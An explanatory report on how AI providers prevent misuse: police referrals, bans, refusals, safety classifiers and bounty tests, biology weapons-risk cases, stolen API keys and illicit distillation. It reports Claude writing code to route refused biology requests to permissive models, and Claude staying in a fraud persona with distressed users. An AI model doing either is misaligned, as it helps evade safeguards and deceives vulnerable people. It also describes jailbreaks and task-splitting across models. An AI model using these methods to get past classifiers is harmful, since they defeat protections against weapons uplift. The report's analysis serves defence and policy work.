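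Mistakenly referring a user to the police can do more damage than mistakenly banning them. Beyond losing a service, they may have officers come to their home because they wrote a violent short story or confided a thought that frightened them. Such a visit could itself endanger someone who is suicidal. OpenAI has said it is cautious partly because unnecessary police involvement may distress individuals and families. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms". He added that police have often failed to respond properly to reports, and many mistaken reports would leave them less time for each.

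Everyone else also loses privacy. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI is also being sued for failing to pass one user's chats to the police. In Canada, the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner told The Logic that people should not have to sacrifice civil liberties to be safe online. A low threshold could even reduce the number of warnings, if people with violent thoughts stop confiding in monitored chatbots or move to models that nobody monitors.

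A lower threshold also doesn't help if the provider never notices the user. OpenAI says it identified an account believed to belong to the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University only after it learned of the attack. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans. The terms of those plans largely prevent OpenAI from seeing users' chats, although the company reserves the right to monitor for safety. One threat assessor told Mother Jones of half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of which concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces.

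Some of the harm from mistaken referrals comes from sending doubtful cases straight to the police. If a provider could send them to a threat assessment team first, that team could check what else is known about the person and involve the police only if that information supports it. Fewer harmless people would then get a visit from the police, though the provider would make just as many mistaken referrals and would still be disclosing private chats.

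### Exclusion and intervention

An account ban is a form of exclusion, which takes a tool away from a person. Intervention deals with the danger the person poses, for instance by treating them, removing their guns or arresting them. Exclusion can be enough when the crime depends on the tool. The North Korean workers who apparently couldn't do their programming jobs without Claude would have struggled to keep those jobs if they had lost access to every capable model. Van Rootselaar could carry out her attack without ChatGPT, so preventing it required intervention, and OpenAI could intervene only by telling somebody else.

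Banning a user can also make intervention less likely. Other people can see an alarming post on social media and report it, but usually only the provider can see what someone writes to a chatbot. When OpenAI closed the account, it lost track of a user who had worried its own staff. It did not connect her new account with the old one when she came back, so nobody read her new chats knowing what she had written before. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the company seemed to be limiting its corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot."

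Leaving the account open would also have carried a risk, because ChatGPT might have kept helping her. OpenAI could have both closed the account and referred her, as it would now do under its new criteria. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often work around an account ban "and keep going". In one recent case, a banned person regained access to a chatbot, used it to write threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

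## Refusing dangerous requests: five biology cases from 2026

A refusal can stop misuse before the user gets any help, and the provider doesn't need to know who is asking. If a provider could recognise every dangerous request, a banned offender would gain nothing by opening a new account. But a refused user can stay on the service and try again, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter kept using ChatGPT despite many refusals.

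Anthropic is especially strict about refusals in biology, where one successful offender could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026 it described five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The cases therefore test whether a provider can control dangerous help, which isn't quite the same as preventing a crime.

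### Training a model to decline

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, some of it dangerous. Its developer then trains it on examples of good and bad responses until it usually refuses harmful requests. The model can refuse less reliably for some subjects or wordings than for others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how well this training works without the classifiers that normally surround the model. Anthropic sent the model single requests that were harmful or clearly broke the company's rules, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its responses were harmless 94.67 percent of the time through the API with no further instructions, and 99.53 percent of the time on claude.ai, the consumer website, where Anthropic gives it standing safety instructions. So about 53 in every 1,000 harmful requests got some help in the first setting,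 and about 5 in the second.

Some of these failures were mild. Fable 5.1 did worse through the API than the earlier Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It tended to decline the request and then add related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted these responses as failures.

Still, 5 in 1,000 matters if the offender keeps trying. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 38 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse similar ones, though the offender may also learn something from each refusal.

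When training is the only safeguard, models rarely turn away harmless users. In tests using harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and 0.34 percent on claude.ai.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

Safety classifiers are separate programs that a jailbreak has to get past in addition to the model's own training. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow.

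The most serious threat to them is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, using ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers performed well, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first generation needed 23 percent more computing and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic.

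The older design judged the request and the answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a classifier that reads both together while the model is still writing, because some answers look harmless until one knows the question. To reduce the compute this takes, they first screen traffic with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal signals that takes almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

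Paid testers attacked each version. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts to break it | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
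| Answer read together with request | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

The final version clearly costs less than the previous one, but whether it is more robust is less certain. If the two versions were equally easy to break, testers would have found an average of about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none nearly half the time. The bounty results may also overstate the system's robustness. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

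Even a successful jailbreak may give an offender poor help. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design and found that both lowered the model's score on a hard science test, from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32.3 percent with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a better attack might weaken the model less.

Results for the newer models are similar. According to SecurityWeek, an outsider said soon after Fable 5's release that he had jailbroken it, but Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic says US government testers agreed that the model's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". For Fable 5.1, Anthropic has found no jailbreak of critical severity, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to use and effective across many tasks.

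### How often classifiers block harmless users

The final system from the tests would have refused 0.05 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Some of those requests were presumably dangerous, so it would have blocked an even smaller share of harmless ones. The improvement is smaller than the first generation's refusal rate of 0.38 percent suggests, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent.

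These classifiers were meant only to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much broader classifier, which blocked almost all biology. The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) the next day. A user who triggers the classifier still gets an answer, but from a less capable model.

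Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users capabilities they could find nowhere else. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic therefore set a wider safety margin than it had for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company accepted more wrongly blocked requests to be more confident of catching harmful ones.

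In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still doesn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it is of little use to professional biologists and drug developers.

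That remaining gap will be harder to close. A better classifier can tell a student's homework from research on a dangerous virus, but much of that research is dual-use. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

### The chikungunya grant and the operator who came back

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, on the chikungunya virus. Chikungunya spreads through mosquitoes and causes severe pain and fever that can last for months. The research concerned how well the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Such work could help develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous.

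The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic investigated anyway, partly because the application presented the researchers as civilians but included plans to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. In the same month, it banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies.

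The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. Before the ban, the platform could already send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The operator now extended this by sending biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator described the task as reducing excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results, which emphasised the functions the virus lost rather than those it gained.

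Detection worked very well here. The provider recognised the dangerous request before giving any help with it, which it had failed to do in the extortion and espionage cases of 2025. The other two shares in the formula for crime prevented were close to zero, because the operator got back in and found a substitute. The operator also learned from the refusals which requests to send elsewhere.

The refusals and bans did not stop the work, but they may still have achieved something. If the permissive models were worse at biology than Claude, the researchers got worse help. Anthropic also learned about a project and a supply network it might otherwise have missed.

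### Bird flu research on weaker models

In the second case, a researcher in a region Anthropic doesn't serve spent several weeks studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The viruses studied kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between humans. Research on how they might do so could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early if one emerged naturally. It could also show someone how to create one, or lead to a laboratory accident.

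The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning, data analysis and writing, using only Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says this is because the classifiers on its stronger models reliably block such work. It estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical and provided limited uplift.

This was also displacement, but it helped the provider because the substitute model was clearly worse. A refusal can reduce harm without driving a user away entirely. The benefit depends on the gap between the models, so it will shrink as cheap models improve, unless Anthropic extends its stricter safeguards to them. The researcher was also still making some progress. Anthropic judged the project to be at a very early stage, though the group probably had physical access to the viruses.

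### Three projects that the classifier let through

In the other three cases the classifier did little, and mostly for good reasons.

One case involved a reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The research aimed to identify which viral genes disable a particular immune defence and to confirm that a virus without such a gene is weaker. Claude helped because the stated goal was a weaker virus. But Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen those genes.

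Another researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom components, and then a system that designs improved versions of them. The programme's stated purpose was to develop medicines, including new painkillers and antidepressants. The atlas also covered molecules that can cause paralysis, and some of the toxins they come from are under export control. The researcher's citations showed that they knew the work was dual-use, and the results went into a state-supported programme.

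The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, again in a largely medical context. The projects included work on part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. The researcher used Claude to write progress reports, with instructions to keep the descriptions of these agents vague. The vagueness could have been meant to hide a weapons programme, but it could equally reflect ordinary secrecy about unpublished work or a state funder's rules.

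Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so it let through most of the work on new venoms and toxins. The company banned these researchers in May 2026 and said it did so because they had used Claude from unsupported regions. Based on the published account, they would have kept their accounts if they had been in a supported region.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, credits Anthropic with voluntarily blocking five concerning chats and warns that no legal guardrails back up that choice. The warning is fair, but saying the chats were blocked is too generous, because in four of the five cases Claude had already helped with the research before Anthropic banned anyone.

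Anthropic found more projects like these when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It counted about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking all 35 because of who was behind them would mainly have stopped harmless research.

### The dating apps

The Chinese studio with the fake dating apps presented a similar problem in a field that involves no dangerous knowledge. Claude wrote at most about 94 messages for each real person it talked to, and most of them could have come from any flirtatious stranger.

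The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and many such apps are legal. This one was a fraud because it advertised falsely and charged for messages. Neither the advertising nor the charges appeared in the conversations, so Anthropic concluded that no conversation revealed the deception. The studio also included real people in the app, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and reassure anyone who had doubts.

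In a few conversations, users told a persona that they were seriously ill or in acute distress, and in a small number of the sampled cases Claude noted the harm in its reasoning. Claude stayed in character anyway. Better training might have changed those responses, but it would not have ended the fraud, because the great majority of conversations contained nothing to refuse.

Anthropic could require Claude to admit to being an AI whenever a person sincerely asks, a rule that doesn't depend on detecting fraud. The studio had instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, so this rule would have made the scam harder to sustain. It would slightly harm legitimate role-play, because an app's users would sometimes break the illusion by asking. Such a rule works only where a crime depends on one recognisable kind of answer, and most crimes don't.

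### What the text of a request leaves out

A classifier evaluates text, but the difference between a vaccine project and a weapons project may be the user's intention. Even the user may not know the project's purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had used Claude, every message could have been sincere, and questioning them would not have revealed the purpose of the work.

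The limit can be written as a formula:

odds of harm after a request = odds of harm before it × (how often harmful users send it ÷ how often legitimate users send it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 people who ask advanced virology questions intends harm. If harmful and legitimate users are equally likely to send a particular request, the fraction in brackets equals 1, and the chance that the sender intends harm is still 1 in 1,000. No classifier can improve on that estimate, because the text contains no evidence either way. If harmful users are 5,000 times as likely to send the request, the chance rises to about 83 percent. Requests for help with a known weapon fall into this second group because hardly any legitimate user needs such help, so a provider can block them all without asking about intent.

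Blocking every ambiguous request turns away 999 legitimate researchers for each harmful one. Anthropic did roughly this when it released Fable 5, because it judged that one catastrophe would outweigh a great deal of inconvenience. The same reasoning would be hard to defend for flirtatious messages, where the worst outcome is much less severe.

Offenders can also divide a task so that no part of it looks harmful. Anthropic saw this in the case of the Iranian phishing developer, whose openly malicious requests Claude mostly refused. Outside testers have since tried the method for computer intrusion. According to Anthropic, a firm called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1. It never got one from that model alone, but in four sessions it produced one by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with the critical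 steps from a weaker model. Each company's classifier would have processed only part of the plan. The method was slow, specific to each task and dependent on skilled people, so it's poorly suited to novices.

Sometimes the evidence of intent is in a different conversation. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to request quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers for goods with civilian and military uses. Anthropic found each request mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings to a director that explicitly described the effort as a way to evade European trade controls. A classifier that looks at one exchange at a time would probably allow the requests for quotes, while a review of the whole account connects them with the briefings. The manager could have defeated such a review by writing the briefings without Claude.

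This case also shows that whether a request is criminal can depend on the buyer and the country. A hospital supplier might routinely ask the price of a magnetic sensor. The same request may be part of an offence if the sensor is going to a Russian arms maker, but only under European rules, which a Moscow court is unlikely to enforce. The bird flu and chikungunya projects may well have been legal, and even publicly funded, where the scientists worked. To decide whether a request was criminal, a classifier would need the user's country, the final customer and the current export rules. Providers enforce their own usage policies instead, which is simpler but makes a refusal or a ban weak evidence that anyone broke the law.

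### Filters for known dangers, checks for the rest

Anthropic concludes from the last two biology cases that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It reasons that a classifier can't allow the benefits of dual-use research while preventing the harm if it can't identify intent.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, reach a similar view from outside the company. They write about specialised tools for designing proteins. Nobody can reliably predict whether a new design will be dangerous, and screening it against known pathogens will miss a threat that resembles none of them. They propose a know-your-customer system in which a university or other research institution vouches for each user. The provider would still screen the results and watch for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's declared purpose. If a user generates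 sequences that resemble flu proteins, a reviewer can let the work continue if the user is developing a flu vaccine, but should look more closely if the user claims to study mitochondria.

In the formula above, a check on users lowers the odds of harm before anyone sends a request. If it keeps out nine in ten harmful users and few legitimate ones, those odds fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and the provider can answer ambiguous questions at an acceptable risk. This is an advantage over a classifier, which cannot tell the two groups apart when they send the same text.

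But the evidence doesn't support "only". The classifiers worked as Anthropic intended in the chikungunya and bird flu cases, and in the bounty tests they withstood skilled attackers while barely affecting ordinary users. The August update also shows that much of the blocked biology was never seriously dual-use, and that ordinary users could regain access to it without verifying their identity. The argument for checking users is strong for virology, toxicology and molecular design, but weak for most other biology. Anthropic itself settles on a more moderate position, in which filters restrict the most dangerous content and vetted users get access to more.

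Classifiers are also aimed at the people AI helps most. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but does not think it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Blocking requests may therefore prevent a novice's attack altogether, but it mostly just delays experts.

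The five cases show that checks on users can let through people with real scientific credentials. Anthropic describes everyone involved as a working scientist, and the bird flu researcher had a credible institution. A university could have vouched for most of them in good faith. To keep them out, a provider would have to distrust their institution or country, which would again exclude a whole class of users, many of them innocent. A Biopreparat scientist would have passed an identity check easily. Feldman and colleagues expect monitoring to catch what vetting misses, but monitoring depends on interpreting the same ambiguous text that a classifier would, with the user's declared purpose as additional evidence.

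Anthropic has begun to offer such access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply to the programme, and those accepted get safeguards that permit more biology. How accurately the programme distinguishes vaccine laboratories from weapons laboratories will matter more as the models improve.

Neither approach stops a user who can switch to another model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of controlling AI systems in use and found that the technology for most of them already works. That finding holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. The operator in the chikungunya case was capable enough to build a platform for dozens of scientists and had a competitor's model ready for the questions that Claude refused.

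## Stolen keys and resold access

The scientists on the chikungunya platform reached Claude through a middleman, so Anthropic dealt with the operator rather than the people asking about viruses. Other offenders use an API key or login stolen from a customer who knows nothing about them, and the provider's records show only the company paying for the account.

### What a key identifies

*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) compares an API key to a credit card number, because anyone who holds it can spend on the owner's account. A stolen session token, the data that keeps someone logged in, similarly lets whoever holds it use the account without entering a password or passing a second login check, according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*.

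A banned user can therefore return under the name of a business that has never broken a rule. Identity checks at sign-up don't help, because the real owner has already passed them. Excluding a country doesn't help either if the owner is elsewhere and the provider checks only the account.

In principle, refusals still work when a key is stolen. A classifier evaluates the text of a request, so a thief who asks for help with a known pathogen should get the same refusal as the key's owner. An account with special permissions would therefore be worth more to a thief. Anthropic describes one group that attacked AI vendors hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model.

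When the provider does notice the misuse, banning the account is a poor remedy because it would shut down the victim's own software while the thief moved to another key. Cancelling the stolen key does less damage, but the person who was using it remains free and may remain unidentified.

### Thieves, brokers, resellers and buyers

Some criminal groups now break into companies solely to get AI access, according to Anthropic. They often sell it through brokers, who supply resellers. Resellers pool stolen keys and logins and replace them as they run out. Attackers also buy from brokers directly or steal keys for their own use.

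According to Anthropic, a criminal can resell a stolen key, use it to run AI at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner, since the activity appears to be theirs. This cover defeats an access ban. One hope was that bans would also make each attempted crime more expensive, but an attacker avoids that expense when the victim pays for the computing.

Many of the buyers aren't otherwise criminals. Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that sell discounted AI access, often through Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Many customers are developers who want a lower price, and some are rivals who want to train their own models on a strong model's answers. Buyers pay anonymously for the seller's own credits. Unit 42 attributes the market partly to high prices and partly to regional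 restrictions, so a provider that excludes a country also creates customers for the resellers.

A reseller's account also hides each customer's activity among that of the others. In the orthopoxvirus case, more than a dozen unrelated people were working through one account. Banning a reseller's account cuts off all its customers at once, but it doesn't identify them or stop them from using another reseller.

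### Size and prices

Most of the independent evidence comes from security companies. They see the victims who call for help and also sell protection, so their cases probably lean towards the expensive ones. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during the year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), several had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used, so even a company that doesn't use AI can end up supplying it to criminals.

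One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models. Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. In one incident, an attacker used stolen keys to send more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and a single victim received a bill of almost $1 million. At that price, a reseller would need about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay such a bill itself.

Another marketplace offered models from over 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the official price and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* how their company, Pillar Security, used decoy AI systems to uncover the campaign behind the marketplace. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day according to Techzine's *First large-scale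 LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. This shows strong interest in stealing AI access, but not how many thieves there are, because one automated scanner can account for thousands of sessions.

Stolen credentials seem plentiful. Okta examined a collection of data, stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It contained dozens of valid API keys and thousands of working session tokens for AI providers and other large technology companies. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* explains that sellers give away collections like this one to advertise weekly or monthly subscriptions to more stolen data.

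### Three weeks on a victim's key

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whose thefts of company data appear among Anthropic's fraud and intrusion cases, stole AI keys from several organisations they broke into, then switched to those keys for their own attacks. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. One of them also kept building an online shop for stolen payment cards, at a web address that imitated the French national police's.

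Attackers can do much of their damage in far less than three weeks. Another affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. At that pace, someone would have to cancel a stolen key within hours to prevent much of the harm. But the owner may not look at the bill for weeks, and the provider has to distinguish the thief's requests from the customer's own, which may number in the thousands.

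Anthropic's bans would have hindered the affiliates more if the affiliates had depended on their own accounts, but each successful break-in could give them AI access for the next one.

### A hacktivist with no account to ban

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker, acting alone for a political cause, spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The campaign relied entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker broke into at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. They also built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement by name.

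There was no account in the hacktivist's name to close. The hacktivist also spread requests over several keys, where they mixed with the owners' ordinary traffic. This makes Anthropic's reviews of whole accounts less effective, because each account contains only a fraction of the campaign among a large amount of innocent activity.

Better protection of keys might have hindered this campaign considerably. Anthropic says campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier, so Claude probably let one person do the work of a team. But the hacktivist also used other AI models to check findings, and might have moved more of the work to them after losing access to Claude.

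### The reseller that robbed its customers

A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic login details. The group then sold those details to other resellers.

Unit 42 warns that resellers may switch customers to inferior models and search their sessions for sensitive data. This harms honest customers, who handed over their accounts and got a model they hadn't ordered. The provider may later blame them for what a stranger does with the login. For a banned offender, the risk is a small additional obstacle. A criminal cheated this way is unlikely to complain to the police, and an extortionist who uses such a service may also be giving the details of a planned attack to another thief.

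The fraud also makes the supply harder to stop. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thief each new login. Resetting the account achieves little while that software remains.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

The best-documented legal action involves Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, and in December it sued ten people, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The following month a judge let Microsoft seize a website it considered central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

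Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network of creators, providers and end users that the company calls Storm-2139. Its members altered AI services and resold access to them, along with detailed instructions for producing nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The amended complaint names developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, as The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports.

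Microsoft's lawsuit identified people who had been using other customers' keys, which closing accounts could not have done. But it is a civil case, so the court can award damages or seize a website but can't send anyone to prison, and most of the named developers live outside the United States. One company's lawsuit also doesn't protect other companies' models. Microsoft alleges that a defendant in Hong Kong ran a version of the tool for Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

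The trade shows little sign of shrinking since the suit. Security researchers documented the first attacks of this kind in May 2024, and less than two years later *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) described a black market. In November 2026 Google expected the illicit resale market to keep growing. The suit may have deterred some sellers, but nobody counted sellers before and after it, and rising demand for AI could easily hide such an effect.

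### Protecting the keys

Most key owners could do more to limit the trade. Unit 42 recommends spending limits with alerts, keys that expire quickly, and rules that make a key work only from the company's own network. Google also advises restricting each key to particular models. Many providers set no spending limit by default because they don't want to interrupt a paying customer. Unit 42 says victims have very few ways to recover the money. The victim therefore bears most of the cost of a stolen key, although the provider is better placed to make safe settings the default.

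A spending limit on each key hurts resellers more than hackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that every key stops working after $500 of use in a day. A reseller whose customers use $100,000 worth of AI a day then needs 200 stolen keys at a time, where one might have been enough before. A hacker who uses $300 a day stays under the limit. Expiring keys and network rules would affect both.

These measures are sensible, but we lack evidence that they have reduced the trade. Unit 42 has seen thieves put an exposed key into a transfer station within minutes, and in such cases charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the theft. This shows what can happen to unprotected keys, but to learn how much protection helps, a provider would have to compare thefts among customers who use it with thefts among similar customers who don't.

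### Whom the obstacles put off

Defenders of access bans can reply that stolen access is still worse for criminals than having their own account, because it takes money or skill to get, can stop working at any moment, and leaves traces. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Jet Night has admitted to outages on its public channel, and that Google thinks they happen when victims notice the theft and cancel their keys. The ShinyHunters affiliate with the payment-card shop accidentally exposed the address of a server used in the attacks. Okta considers the misuse of stolen sessions harder, but not impossible, to detect.

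These obstacles should discourage casual offenders more than committed ones. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim, and a $60 subscription is less than 0.1% of that. Someone who wants to write a few threatening messages has no such income and may lose interest. An attacker who needs access for a few hours is also less affected by interruptions than someone who relies on the service every day.

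Bans could keep out many offenders without preventing much harm. Suppose 800 offenders are banned, of whom 700 are casual and 100 are committed, and the committed ones cause half of the harm. If 70 percent of the casual offenders stay out but only 10 percent of the committed ones do, the bans keep out 500 offenders, or 62.5 percent. They prevent at most 40 percent of the harm, and less if some of those 500 find a substitute elsewhere.

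The real percentages are unknown. Anthropic's cases show that some committed offenders weren't deterred, but they can't show how many casual offenders were, since a person who gives up leaves nothing to investigate. There is even some evidence against the idea that bans deter casual offenders. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that the security company Sysdig recorded a sharp rise in requests made with stolen access in the first half of 2024, and that most of them were for role-play. The Storm-2139 customers who made celebrity images don't look like hardened criminals either. Resellers do the difficult part, so even an unskilled buyer needs only a way to pay.

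Resellers are also starting to sell stolen access together with tools that use it. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums that ran on stolen keys. A buyer of such a tool may not need to know how to get a key. Offenders who overcome these obstacles do not have to belong to a group, since the hacktivist worked alone. Persistence and some technical ability seem to matter more.

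Many banned users don't need this market yet because they can open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. If providers made that harder by checking identity at sign-up, some banned users would probably give up, but others would have a new reason to pay a reseller.

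## Copied and downloadable models

Someone with a stolen key still uses the model on the provider's computers, so the provider can cut them off by cancelling the key. But a rival company can train its own model on Claude's answers, and a developer can publish a model's files for anyone to run. A banned offender may then find a substitute that the original provider can't withdraw.

### A country ban and 24,000 fraudulent accounts

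Distillation is an ordinary technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it to someone else's model covertly and on an industrial scale.

For national security reasons, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it nevertheless attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

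That is about 670 exchanges per account. A ban stops the company from collecting more answers through one account, but the company keeps those it already has, so the provider has to act early as well as often. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The campaigns then grew. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in one of Alibaba's two main pools, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Anthropic says the answers helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

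These are one company's findings about its commercial rivals. AI Digests' *Anthropic Accuses DeepSeek of Stealing Models Through 24,000 Fake Accounts* (2026) reports that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when the accusation appeared, and points out that Anthropic could have banned the accounts quietly. But Anthropic describes fairly specific evidence. For example, it matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms.

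In a joint advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a similar accusation against Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies believe the campaigns date back to at least late 2024 and are central to how these companies develop AI. The advisory may draw on the American companies' own data, so it isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

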